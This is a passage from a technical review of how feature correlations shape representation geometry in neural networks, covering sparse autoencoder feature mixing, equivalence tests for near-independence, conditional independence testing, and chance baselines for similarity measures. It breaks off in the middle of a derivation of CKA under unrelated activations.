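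Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of the bottleneck with 12 artificial features, correlated in a ring so that each tended to be active with its neighbours, like the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions in the bottleneck, the network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it used pairs of opposite directions, as the standard account predicts. With 12 dimensions, it gave every feature its own orthogonal direction. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so the size of the violation alone did not determine the geometry.

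In the networks trained on real words, the topic clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The circle of months remained with 1,000 dimensions, and a linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance in the months.

The word "Beatles" shows how much a network can rely on context. The network could barely reconstruct the word when it was alone in the list, but in ordinary lists it explained more than half of the word's variance, because other words, such as the band members' surnames, contributed. These other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test lists that contained "Beatles". When they occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative offset suppressed the false reading.

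One network can therefore handle interference in both ways, and word frequency affects the balance between them. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while recovering another 4,073 required the ReLU.

There is good evidence that the correlations caused these shapes. The months form the same circle in a principal component analysis of the word lists themselves, before any network is involved. Lengthening the text blocks also strengthened the shared patterns, and a linear decoder could then reproduce more of the network's output. But longer blocks also contain more words, so this comparison violates two assumptions of the standard account at once and can't separate the effect of correlation from that of having more active features.

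A circle can also arise without any correlations in the input. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no numbers tended to occur together, but the network still arranged them in circles. It needed the sines and cosines of angles for the calculation, and plotting those values produces a circle. Keeping only the directions for these values lowered accuracy from 100 to 94 percent, while removing only those directions lowered it to 3 percent. Karkada and colleagues found that even the circle of months can survive the erasure of all direct evidence about which months occur together. The shape alone therefore doesn't identify its cause, and Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether it matches the actual pattern of co-occurrence.

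A network can arrange words sensibly without representing each one accurately. Words still formed meaningful clusters when the network reconstructed less than 30 percent of their variance. A network may place a rare medical term among other medical terms because it has learned what they have in common, without storing enough information to tell that term from its neighbours.

The main results come from a network that only compresses lists of words. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words it had seen so far rather than predict the next one. Their experiments show that correlations can produce shapes like those in language models, but not that correlations cause the shapes found in those models.

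### When the tool mixes features that are separate

In both sets of experiments, the researchers knew which features to look for. Researchers studying a real language model usually don't, so they often use a sparse autoencoder to find them. This adds another possible failure, because the autoencoder may recover a different geometry even when the activations have the predicted one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this by generating activations as sums of known, exactly orthogonal directions, so the linear representation hypothesis and orthogonality held by construction and only independence failed. They then varied L0, the average number of directions the autoencoder may use for each input.

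The smallest test had five features, each active 40 percent of the time, so an average of two were active at once. One feature, the hub, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. The autoencoder recovered all five directions with L0 set to 2, but when L0 was set to 1.8, the directions for the other four features each acquired a component of the hub. The researchers had started the autoencoder at the correct answer, so training moved it away from that answer.

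Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 while keeping L0 at 1.8. The mixing had the same sign as the correlation and grew with its size, and there was none at zero. They suggest that in a language model, the direction for "French poetry" might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter" simply because the two rarely occur together.

A two-feature example from the proof shows why training favours the wrong answer. Feature A is active alone in 40 percent of inputs, giving activations (1, 0). A and B are active together in another 40 percent, giving (1, 1), and neither is active in the remaining 20 percent, giving (0, 0). The autoencoder can use only one direction for each input.

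| Direction used when A is active | Squared error for (1, 0) | Squared error for (1, 1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true direction of A, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A mixture, proportional to (3, 2) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixture describes neither feature correctly, but its average error is less than half as large. The same happened in a test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the true directions. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have rejected the correct one.

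Setting L0 too high, at 18, also caused mixing, but many directions were still right, whereas at 5 every direction was affected. Raising a low L0 to 11 during training didn't fully repair the damage, but starting too high and lowering it worked.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove more generally that if some inputs have more active features than the autoencoder may use, small changes that mix the true directions reduce the error. This doesn't fully explain the experiments, which found no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlations. The proof covers any features that are ever active together, correlated or not, and always predicts positive mixing. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the proof simplifies the autoencoder by omitting the offsets used in the experiments. An offset can supply the average contribution of the features that the autoencoder leaves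 out, so only the part that varies with the other features remains to be mixed in.

Mixing of this kind can make orthogonal features look non-orthogonal. Suppose a network represents three features along orthogonal directions, and the autoencoder adds a component of the third to its directions for the first two, so that each has a cosine of 0.3 with the third feature's true direction. The recovered directions for the first two then have a cosine of 0.09 with each other. A researcher who relied on these numbers would conclude that the network's features are not orthogonal, when the autoencoder introduced the overlap.

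Some evidence suggests that this happens with real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 32,768 directions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The directions were best at identifying labelled concepts when L0 was around 200, but most publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true features of either model.

The same researchers suggest choosing the L0 that gives the smallest average absolute cosine similarity between the recovered directions. This usually gave roughly the right value in the artificial data, where the true directions were orthogonal or nearly so. If related features have similar directions in a language model, as they did in the word networks of Prieto and colleagues, the set of directions with the smallest average may not be the correct one.

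### A larger test with several complications

Language models have far more than five or fifty features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It includes superposition, correlations, and a hierarchy in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. They trained several types of autoencoder on it, each with 4,096 directions.

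None of the sparse autoencoders recovered the features perfectly. The researchers scored how well each direction detected its matching feature with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The best type of autoencoder scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels scored 0.974, so nearly all the information was linearly available. Every feature in this experiment is linear by construction, so the autoencoders' errors can't be due to nonlinear features, which researchers sometimes blame for such failures.

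Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the random correlations between features and kept the other settings fixed. With stronger correlations, most types of autoencoder reconstructed the activations better but detected the features slightly worse, as we would expect if the autoencoders mixed correlated features. The match between recovered and true directions showed no clear trend. Correlation had less effect than superposition.

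This is a much weaker effect than in the five-feature test, but the correlations were also weaker. By the benchmark's formula, the underlying variables that switch features on typically have correlations of only about 0.05 in size at the standard setting, compared with 0.4 between features in the smaller test. The hierarchy also creates strong dependence between features, which may hide the effect of adding more. Training an autoencoder with a quarter as many directions as features also favors mixing features, even when L0 is right. The difference between 0.88 and 0.974 therefore can't be attributed to correlation alone.

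### Why the outcomes differ

Dependence between features had different effects in each set of experiments. Shai and colleagues' transformers largely kept the factored structure. Prieto and colleagues' word networks formed clusters and circles instead of the expected polytopes. In the autoencoder tests, the true geometry stayed the same, but the autoencoder recovered a different one.

Much of the difference depends on which resources were limited. The word networks shared directions when they had few dimensions or were penalized for large weights, and the 12 artificial features became orthogonal as soon as there were enough dimensions for all of them. The five-feature autoencoder mixed features when it was limited to fewer directions than the data required, and stopped when the limit was correct. The larger transformers had more than enough dimensions, and Shai and colleagues trained them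 without weight decay, so there was little pressure to merge the processes. When noise made the factored representation inadequate, the transformers added dimensions instead.

We therefore cannot predict a correlation's effect on the geometry from its size alone, just as we could not predict a perturbation's effect without knowing the eigenvalue gap. A researcher applying one of these results to a language model also has to consider how short of dimensions the model is and how strongly its training penalized large weights.

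If an autoencoder finds similar directions for "December" and "Christmas" in a language model, the directions may be similar in the model itself, or the autoencoder may have mixed them. Training more autoencoders with a higher L0 could help show which explanation is right. Similarity caused by too low an L0 should shrink as L0 approaches the right value, while similarity in the model should remain.

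### What artificial data cannot show

An experiment on artificial data can refute a general claim. The five-feature test shows that a sparse autoencoder can fail even when the true directions are exactly orthogonal. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because that depends on how closely real models resemble the test.

Nobody knows the right settings for a realistic test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to choose the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the amount of hierarchy for their benchmark without knowing the true values for any language model. It contains only linear features, but some real features aren't linear. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that no one has thought to include.

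They nevertheless describe their benchmark as a lower bound, reasoning that an autoencoder that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly is very unlikely to work on a real model. This argument works only if the benchmark is easier than a real model in every way that matters, and it may be harder in one respect. They estimate that the benchmark's features interfere with one another considerably more than even trillions of features would in a modern large model, which has many more dimensions. Some of the failures might therefore be milder in such a model.

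Good results on artificial data are at least as hard to transfer. The noise experiments suggest that a factored representation survives when 5 percent of tokens are random, but ordinary text has no known noise level to compare with that figure. Its hidden processes, if it has any, depend on each other in ways that a single number may not describe. To predict a language model's geometry from the measured effect of a violation, researchers first need to measure how far that model's text and activations depart from the assumption.

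## Testing whether separability or independence nearly holds

Researchers usually check an independence assumption with a significance test, which can provide evidence against exact independence but not for near-independence. Suppose someone draws a million texts independently from a huge corpus, half French and half about men, and finds a correlation of 0.01 between language and gender. The standard error of a small correlation, the typical size of its sampling error, is about 1/√N for N independent samples. Here it is 0.001, so the correlation is 10 standard errors from zero, when about 2 is enough for a conventional test to reject exact independence. But in the French example, this correlation only reduces the angle between the estimated directions from 90 to 88.9 degrees.

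With 100 texts, the standard error is 0.1, and a sample correlation of 0.15 isn't significant. The true correlation could still easily be 0.3, which would reduce the angle to 57 degrees. A non-significant result from a small sample is weak evidence that an effect is absent, but researchers often treat it as proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

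Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, credits Joseph Berkson with warning in 1938 that unimportant departures from a hypothesis become detectable as data accumulate. Concepts in real text are almost never exactly independent, so the result of testing for exact independence depends mostly on whether the sample was large enough to detect the dependence.

### Equivalence tests

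In an equivalence test, the researcher starts from the hypothesis that the dependence is large enough to matter and looks for evidence against it. They first fix a margin, the largest violation they will accept as harmless. If the margin is a correlation of 0.05, they usually run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true correlation is 0.05 or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −0.05 or less. If they reject both, they conclude that the correlation lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

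At the usual 5 percent level, each test succeeds if the sample correlation is at least 1.645 standard errors inside its limit. In the sample of a million texts, the correlation of 0.01 is 40 standard errors below the upper limit and 60 above the lower one, so both tests succeed easily. Equivalently, the researcher can check that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Running two tests doesn't require a stricter threshold. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that this is because at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, so the researcher can wrongly reject at most one.

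An ordinary test and an equivalence test can give any combination of results:

| Texts | Sample correlation | Standard error | Evidence that it isn't zero? | Evidence that it is within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.001 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | No | No |

The results in the first row are compatible because the correlation is real but small. The sample in the last row is too small to support either conclusion. A sample needs at least about 1,080 texts to pass this equivalence test, even if its correlation is exactly zero, because the 90 percent interval for a smaller sample extends beyond the margin. If the true correlation is zero, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about 3,400 texts. Halving the margin would quadruple both sample sizes.

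Even a better test would need enough data. Hait proves that, for large samples, the two worst-case error rates of any test add up to at least a minimum that depends on the margin divided by the standard error. Suppose we only want to distinguish true correlations of at most 0.025 in size from those of at least 0.075. With 10,000 texts, the margin of 0.05 is 5 standard errors, and the minimum is about 0.01. With 100 texts, the margin is half a standard error, and the minimum is about 0.8, compared with a sum of 1 for always giving the same answer.

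### Choosing the margin

The best source of a margin is a stability bound. In the French example, the cosine between the estimated directions is at most twice the correlation, so if we can accept a cosine of 0.1, the margin for the correlation is 0.05.

A margin can also come from the intended use. Suppose an engineer makes a model answer in French by adding 20 times the estimated direction to its activations, and can accept a change of 0.2 in the model's representation of gender. A correlation of r changes gender by 20r, so the margin is 0.01. The sample of a million texts doesn't pass this stricter test, because its correlation is right at the limit. Medical researchers choose margins in a similar way. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients start to say they feel slightly better at a difference of 9 millimetres.

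The margin should also apply to a quantity whose scale has a clear meaning. If two concepts each occur in 1 percent of texts, their covariance can't exceed 0.0099, even if they always occur together and their correlation is 1. A small covariance would therefore tell us little. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) deals with a similar problem in networks with two output branches. The theory predicts that a certain effect is exactly zero, and the paper divides the effect by the network's capacity to show it, so that a network with almost no capacity can't pass easily. It sets the margin at 2 percent. Cases where the effect was zero by construction stayed below 1.44 percent, and the weakest mechanism that the paper treated as real reached 5.93 percent. Such control cases help show what a measurement can distinguish, but they don't show that a 2 percent effect is harmless.

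Often the researcher has neither a stability bound nor a definite use from which to set the margin. Lakens suggests setting it to the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. This makes the limits of the study clear, but a small budget then leads to a wide margin, and a dependence that falls within it isn't necessarily harmless.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, recommend reporting the smallest margin the data support. At the 5 percent level, this is the absolute value of the sample correlation plus 1.645 standard errors. For a sample correlation of 0.01, this margin is 0.012 with a million texts and 0.17 with 100. Readers can compare it with the largest correlation they can tolerate for their own purpose.

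Critics have objected that the data always pass a test whose margin comes from the same data, so passing means nothing. Koobs and Koning reply that the reported number is an upper limit on the true effect, which is more useful for decisions than a pass or fail at a margin nobody can justify. The reply is convincing as long as researchers present the number as a limit and don't call the concepts "equivalent to independent". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models, follows this rule. One of its replications ruled out only effects above 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper reports that result as inconclusive.

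Researchers should also fix the confidence level and sample size in advance, or use methods designed for repeated checks. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), checking an ordinary test 100 times during data collection and stopping at the first significant result raised the false positive rate from 5 to 37.6 percent. Adding texts until an equivalence test succeeds carries a similar risk.

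### When the samples are tokens from the same texts

The calculations so far assume independent samples, but a million tokens from 1,000 texts are not a million independent samples. If one token comes from a French text, so do all the others in that text, and if one sentence is about a man, the next one probably is too.

Suppose each token scores 1 if it comes from a French passage about men or an English passage about women, and −1 otherwise. When language and gender are each evenly balanced, the average score is the correlation between them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two tokens from the same text. If each text has m tokens, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the tokens were independent.

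If ρ is 0.1 and each text has 1,000 tokens, this factor is about 101, so the standard error rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The million tokens are then equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 is no longer significant, but it still passes the equivalence test with a margin of 0.05. If each text is in one language and about one gender throughout, ρ is 1 and the million tokens are equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones. The standard error is then 0.032, and the correlation fails the equivalence test because it is only 1.3 standard errors below the margin.

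*Do I Even Need a Multilevel Model?* (2026) presents an equivalence test for the intraclass correlation (ρ) to help researchers decide whether they can ignore grouping in their data. For long texts the equivalence margin would have to be tiny, since even a ρ of 0.01 more than triples the standard error when a text has 1,000 tokens. It is usually safer to calculate one average per text and estimate the standard error from how much these averages vary.

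### Dependence that correlation misses

Two variables can have zero correlation and still be strongly dependent. Suppose a set of product reviews is one-third negative, one-third neutral and one-third positive, with sentiment scores of −1, 0 and 1. All the neutral reviews are short and all the others are long. Sentiment and length are uncorrelated, because long reviews are as often negative as positive, but sentiment determines length.

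Mutual information detects this. It is the KL divergence between the true joint probabilities and those that independence would imply:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)) ].

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result is zero only if the variables are independent. For the reviews it is 0.92 bits, which is all the information about length. For two evenly balanced binary concepts, a small correlation r corresponds to about 0.72r² bits, so a correlation margin of 0.05 becomes 0.0018 bits.

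Mutual information is hard to estimate when the variables have many possible values. Suppose two independent variables each have 1,000 equally likely values. There are a million possible pairs, so in a million samples some pairs occur several times by chance and others never occur. Putting the observed frequencies into the formula gives an estimate that averages about 0.8 bits, although the true value is zero.

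Distance correlation also works for vectors, such as activations. We can calculate it in four steps:

1. For every pair of examples, measure the distance between their values of the first variable, and enter the distances in a table. Make a second table for the second variable.
2. In each table, subtract the row average and the column average from each entry, then add the average of the whole table.
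3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and average the products. This gives the distance covariance.
4. Divide by the square root of the product of the two distance variances, which come from multiplying each table by itself in the same way.

For ordinary vectors, the result is 0 only if the variables are independent, and 1 if one is a rotated, shifted or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. For the reviews, it is 0.32.

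This follows the definition in Dette and Kroll (2024), *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*. Other researchers take the square root, which would give 0.56. The choice of definition affects how strict a given margin is. For two concepts with two values each, Dette and Kroll's version equals the square of the ordinary correlation, so a margin of 0.05 would allow an ordinary correlation of 0.22.

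Dette and Kroll provide an equivalence test for distance correlation, which checks whether it is below a chosen margin. They judge the uncertainty of their estimate by recalculating it on growing portions of the sample and measuring how much it fluctuates. The method also works for a series in which neighbouring observations depend on each other, provided the series behaves the same way throughout and this dependence fades quickly enough as observations get further apart. In their simulations, showing that the distance correlation was below the margin took larger samples than showing that it was above.

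The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces distances with similarities. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two points and ℓ is a length scale that the researcher chooses. The next two steps are the same as for distance covariance. With this similarity, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. The size of HSIC depends on ℓ, so a margin for it is meaningless unless the researcher also states ℓ.

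For categories, *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (Ostrovski, 2026) offers a measure that is easier to interpret. One version is the root mean square of the relative differences between each combination's probability and the value expected under independence. For two evenly balanced concepts with two values each, this equals the size of the correlation. Suppose a researcher classifies texts by five languages and five topics, and all 25 combinations are equally common. With 10,000 texts, the researcher has a 90 percent chance of showing that the typical difference is below 5 percent, but with 100 texts, the lowest limit they could show with the same chance is 52 percent. When a category is rare, researchers using these tests can conclude too readily that independence nearly holds, which is a serious restriction because many concepts are rare.

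The right measure of dependence varies with the conclusion being checked. In the French example, the angle depends only on the ordinary correlation, so any other dependence between language and gender doesn't affect that conclusion. But a theorem that needs full independence, such as Buchholz and Schölkopf's on recovering hidden sources, calls for a measure that also detects the kind of dependence in the product reviews.

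### Why conditional independence is harder to test

Testing conditional independence is straightforward when the variable being conditioned on has only a few values. To test whether the greeting and closing of a letter are independent given its language, a researcher can sort the letters by language and test each group separately. If that variable is continuous, such as how deeply a patient breathes in during a chest X-ray, no two patients have exactly the same value, so they can't be grouped this way.

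Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this problem has no general solution. Suppose a test wrongly reports conditional dependence at most 5 percent of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Then it also reports dependence at most 5 percent of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z, so it detects dependence no better than a test that ignores the data and reports dependence at random 5 percent of the time.

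*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains the reason with an example. Let X and Y each be the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus random noise. They are independent given Z, because Z contains the digit they share. But anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit will see X and Y rise and fall together for no apparent reason and conclude that they are dependent given Z. Shah and Peters show that we can similarly take any conditionally dependent distribution and hide a copy of X in the distant digits of Z. The new distribution is conditionally independent, but its samples look almost the same, so a test that detects the dependence in the original will also wrongly report it in the new one.

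The same trick can mislead equivalence tests. Suppose X and Y are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they are equal when the thirtieth decimal digit of Z is even and opposite when it is odd. They are then completely dependent given Z, but they look exactly independent in data that records Z to only 20 decimal places.

In one sense, then, every continuous distribution is nearly conditionally independent, because tiny changes to the data points can make it so. The mixtures are likewise all nearly piecewise linear. But closeness again depends on the distance we choose. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Shah and Peters prove that some dependent distributions on a bounded range are at least 1/24 away in total variation from every conditionally independent distribution on the same range.

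Practical tests have to rule out such hidden dependence by assumption. Any of the following is enough:

- **Few values:** the third variable takes a limited number of values, and each occurs often.
- **A known distribution:** the researcher knows the probabilities of X for each value of Z, for example because they generated the data themselves.
- **Smoothness:** similar values of Z imply similar probabilities for X and Y, so the researcher can group cases with nearby values.
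- **Accurate prediction:** the researcher can predict the averages of X and Y from Z well enough.

Shah and Peters based their own test, the generalised covariance measure, on the last assumption. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors for each example, and checks whether the average product is zero. The false-alarm rate is correct for large samples if, among other conditions, the product of the mean squared errors of the estimated averages of X and Y given Z is much smaller than 1/N. With 10,000 examples and variables of variance 1, mean squared errors well below 0.01 would be enough. In a related family of tests, He and colleagues traced frequent false alarms to inaccurate predictions of this kind. The generalised covariance measure can also miss a dependence that is positive for some values of Z and negative for others, because the products then cancel.

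Weakening the guarantee helps only a little. Many tests guarantee only that, for each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate will eventually be correct as the sample grows, but give no sample size at which this happens. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that even such a test can't reliably detect every dependent distribution. A test can detect all dependence above a chosen threshold, but the sample size needed has no general limit.

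For text, the third variable is often the sequence of tokens so far. Tokens are discrete, so Shah and Peters's theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the practical problem is much the same. Even in Shai and colleagues' small experiments, 432 tokens could form about 10²¹ sequences of length eight, so hardly any full sequence would occur twice. In ordinary text, a researcher therefore has to assume that similar contexts have similar effects, and the test is only as reliable as that assumption.

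### The cost of tolerating small violations

Even without a third variable, showing that a whole distribution is close to the ideal can take far more data than checking whether it matches exactly. Suppose two words can each take 1,000 values, giving a million possible pairs. If we know how often each value of each word occurs, independence determines the probability of every pair, and we can compare sampled pairs with those probabilities.

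Computer scientists distinguish two versions of this problem. Identity testing checks whether a distribution equals the reference exactly or is far from it in total variation distance. This requires on the order of √n samples, where n is the number of possible outcomes. Tolerant testing checks whether the distribution is close to the reference or far from it. If "close" means at most half the distance that counts as far, this requires on the order of n/log n samples. With a million outcomes and constants omitted, identity testing requires about 1,000 samples and tolerant testing about 72,000.

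Tolerant testing is difficult because distributions at very different distances from the reference can have the same expected number of repeated outcomes. If all million outcomes are equally likely, as in the reference, 1,000 samples contain about half a matching pair on average. The expected number doubles if only half the outcomes can occur, but it also doubles if a single outcome has a probability of 0.001 and the rest stay equally likely. The total variation distance from the reference is 0.5 in the first case and only 0.001 in the second. Identity testing allows us to reject both distributions, since neither equals the reference, but in tolerant testing we must reject the first and accept the second, so counting matches is not enough. With more data we could easily spot one unusually common outcome, but small departures spread over many outcomes are much harder to recognize.

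Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out what happens between these two versions. If we want to accept distances up to ε₁ and reject distances of ε₂ or more, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) × max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²).

They also give a method that needs at most about log n times as many samples. For a million outcomes and ε₂ = 0.5, the formula gives 4,000 samples with no tolerance, about 7,000 if we accept distances up to 0.01, and about 76,000 for distances up to 0.25. A tolerance of around 0.001 adds very few samples.

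The difference can be even greater. In *Identity testing under label mismatch*, Canonne and Wimmer (2021) studied distributions known to match the reference except that the labels may be mixed up. For n outcomes, identity testing then takes on the order of (log n)² samples, or about 190 when n is a million, while tolerant testing takes almost n samples.

These results don't apply to a single correlation, for which about 3,400 samples can be enough. Testing whether every pair of words has nearly the probability that independence predicts takes many more samples than testing whether one number is small. A researcher can therefore use far less data by identifying the quantity that a theorem's stability bound depends on and testing only that.

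### Estimating the overlap between two classes

Testing linear separability requires similar care, because a probe can separate its training examples perfectly even if the classes overlap completely. Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the probability of this when N points in d dimensions are divided into two classes at random and no hyperplane contains more than d of the points. The probability that some hyperplane separates the classes without error equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

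With up to d + 1 points, this probability is 1. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can therefore separate 4,097 such activations perfectly, whatever their labels. With 8,194 points, half of all possible labellings are separable. With 9,000, the probability is far below one in a trillion. Perfect separation of 9,000 training examples would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, but it wouldn't show that the classes never overlap in new examples.

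The standard remedy is to fit the probe on some of the texts and count its errors on others. Each text should go entirely into one group, because tokens from the same text are too similar to provide an independent check. If a probe makes no errors on 3,000 independent new examples, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 0.1 percent. This is a one-sided equivalence test, and it cannot establish that the overlap is exactly zero. The tiny error that Zhang and colleagues reported for tench was measured on the data used for fitting, so it doesn't measure how much the classes would overlap in new photographs.

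A probe can make errors on new examples for several reasons. The classes may overlap, so that even the best possible classifier would make mistakes. If the one-word text "Table" is English in 60 percent of cases and French in 40 percent, any classifier that sees only the text will be wrong on it at least 40 percent of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs. The boundary between the classes may also be curved, so that a linear probe makes errors a more flexible classifier could avoid. Or the probe may have had too few training examples to find the best hyperplane.

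Researchers can partly separate the causes of a linear probe's error. If the error on new examples keeps falling as the training set grows, the probe had too little data. If it levels off at 4 percent but a nonlinear classifier reaches 0.5 percent, most of the remaining error comes from the probe's linear boundary rather than from real overlap between the classes. Apart from sampling error, any classifier's error on new examples is an upper limit on the lowest error that any classifier could achieve.

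Lower limits on the achievable error are harder to find. Identical inputs with different labels provide one, because no classifier can get both right. Another comes from the error of a classifier that gives each example the label of its nearest neighbour. With unlimited data and two classes, a nearest-neighbour error of 5 percent implies that the lowest achievable error is between 2.6 and 5 percent. In thousands of dimensions, though, the nearest-neighbour error may be far from its unlimited-data value even with a large sample.

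A small error rate supports a conclusion only if the conclusion still roughly holds when there are a few errors. The widest-gap result lacks this stability, so no error rate above zero is low enough to guarantee a conclusion that depends on it. A researcher who wants to rely on a probe's direction should therefore also fit the probe several times on different random halves of the texts and measure how much its direction changes.

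## Comparing a geometric finding with what chance produces

In a space with thousands of dimensions, some geometric patterns appear by chance. Two directions chosen at random are almost orthogonal, and large sets of unrelated activations can look similar. Researchers therefore need a null model, a comparison built without the claimed structure.

### Random directions and random subspaces

For two random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can rotate the coordinates so that the first vector is (1, 0, 0, …). The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

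For d = 2,048, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.022, and 95 percent of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.02 between the directions for French and "about men" in such a model would therefore be consistent with both a theorem predicting orthogonality and chance. Randomly chosen categories can look like a hierarchy of concepts for a similar reason. By contrast, a cosine of 0.5 between "December" and "Christmas" would be more than 20 standard deviations from zero.

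The chance baseline for cosine similarity rises if a researcher searches for the most similar pair. Among the roughly 500,000 pairs formed by 1,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.11 in absolute value. The baseline also rises if the activations don't spread evenly across dimensions. If they vary equally in only 100 of the 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.1.

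Shai and colleagues' measure of the overlap between subspaces, which runs from 0 to 1, has a similar baseline. To calculate the overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces, we choose k orthogonal unit vectors that span the first, project each onto the second, and average the squared lengths of the projections. If the second subspace is chosen at random in a d-dimensional space, with no direction favored, each projection keeps on average k/d of the vector's squared length, so the expected overlap is k/d. This is 0.017 for the two-dimensional subspaces in their 120-dimensional transformers, and 0.5 for 1,024-dimensional subspaces in a 2,048-dimensional space.

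To support a claim of similarity, the overlap between two subspaces has to exceed this baseline of k/d. Chance already produces near-orthogonal directions, so a researcher needs an overlap below k/d to show that training made the subspaces more orthogonal than chance would. An equivalence test is enough to show that the overlap is too small to matter, but it doesn't identify the cause.

An untrained network is sometimes a better comparison than random vectors. In Uselis and colleagues' image models, the steps for different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.1. Random vectors in 512 dimensions would be more orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, but the steps in an untrained network were much less orthogonal. The untrained network is more relevant to whether training produced the geometry, because its activations also share directions for reasons unrelated to the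 concepts.

### The claim that networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) started a long dispute about chance similarity when they proposed, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared networks by how each one relates its inputs to one another, so the networks could have different numbers of dimensions. Their main measure is the share of an input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common.

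Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks also agreed more with one another. The researchers then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models about which items were neighbours.

The supporting argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* relies on what the project page calls "a particular idealized world". In that world, certain learners converge on a representation in which the inner product of two events' vectors equals the events' pointwise mutual information. This is the logarithm of how many times more often the events occur together than they would by chance.

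*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the idealization that every sensor is a deterministic bijection, meaning that each event produces exactly one observation and each observation comes from exactly one event. Photographs and captions would then have identical co-occurrence statistics, so a model of either would learn the same representation. But real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that this problem may limit convergence, using the example of touch, which conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

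### How size inflates similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can appear more alike without being so. The first is width, the number of dimensions in the activations. It affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when pairs of inputs that have a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other. We can write linear CKA as

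CKA = S₁₂ / √(S₁₁ S₂₂),

where S₁₂ is the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of the first model and every coordinate of the second. S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the same sums for each model compared with itself.

Suppose the two models' activations are unrelated, and each model's coordinates have variance 1 and no correlation with one another. Gröger and colleagues prove that for n inputs and widths d₁ and d₂, the average of S₁₂ is

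d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

The true covariances between the models are all zero, but sampling error gives each of the d₁d₂ measured covariances an average square of 1/(n − 1).

The same reasoning gives an approximate value for CKA when both models have width d. In S₁₁, the d variances contribute about d, and sampling error in the covariances adds about d²/n. The CKA of unrelated activations is therefore about

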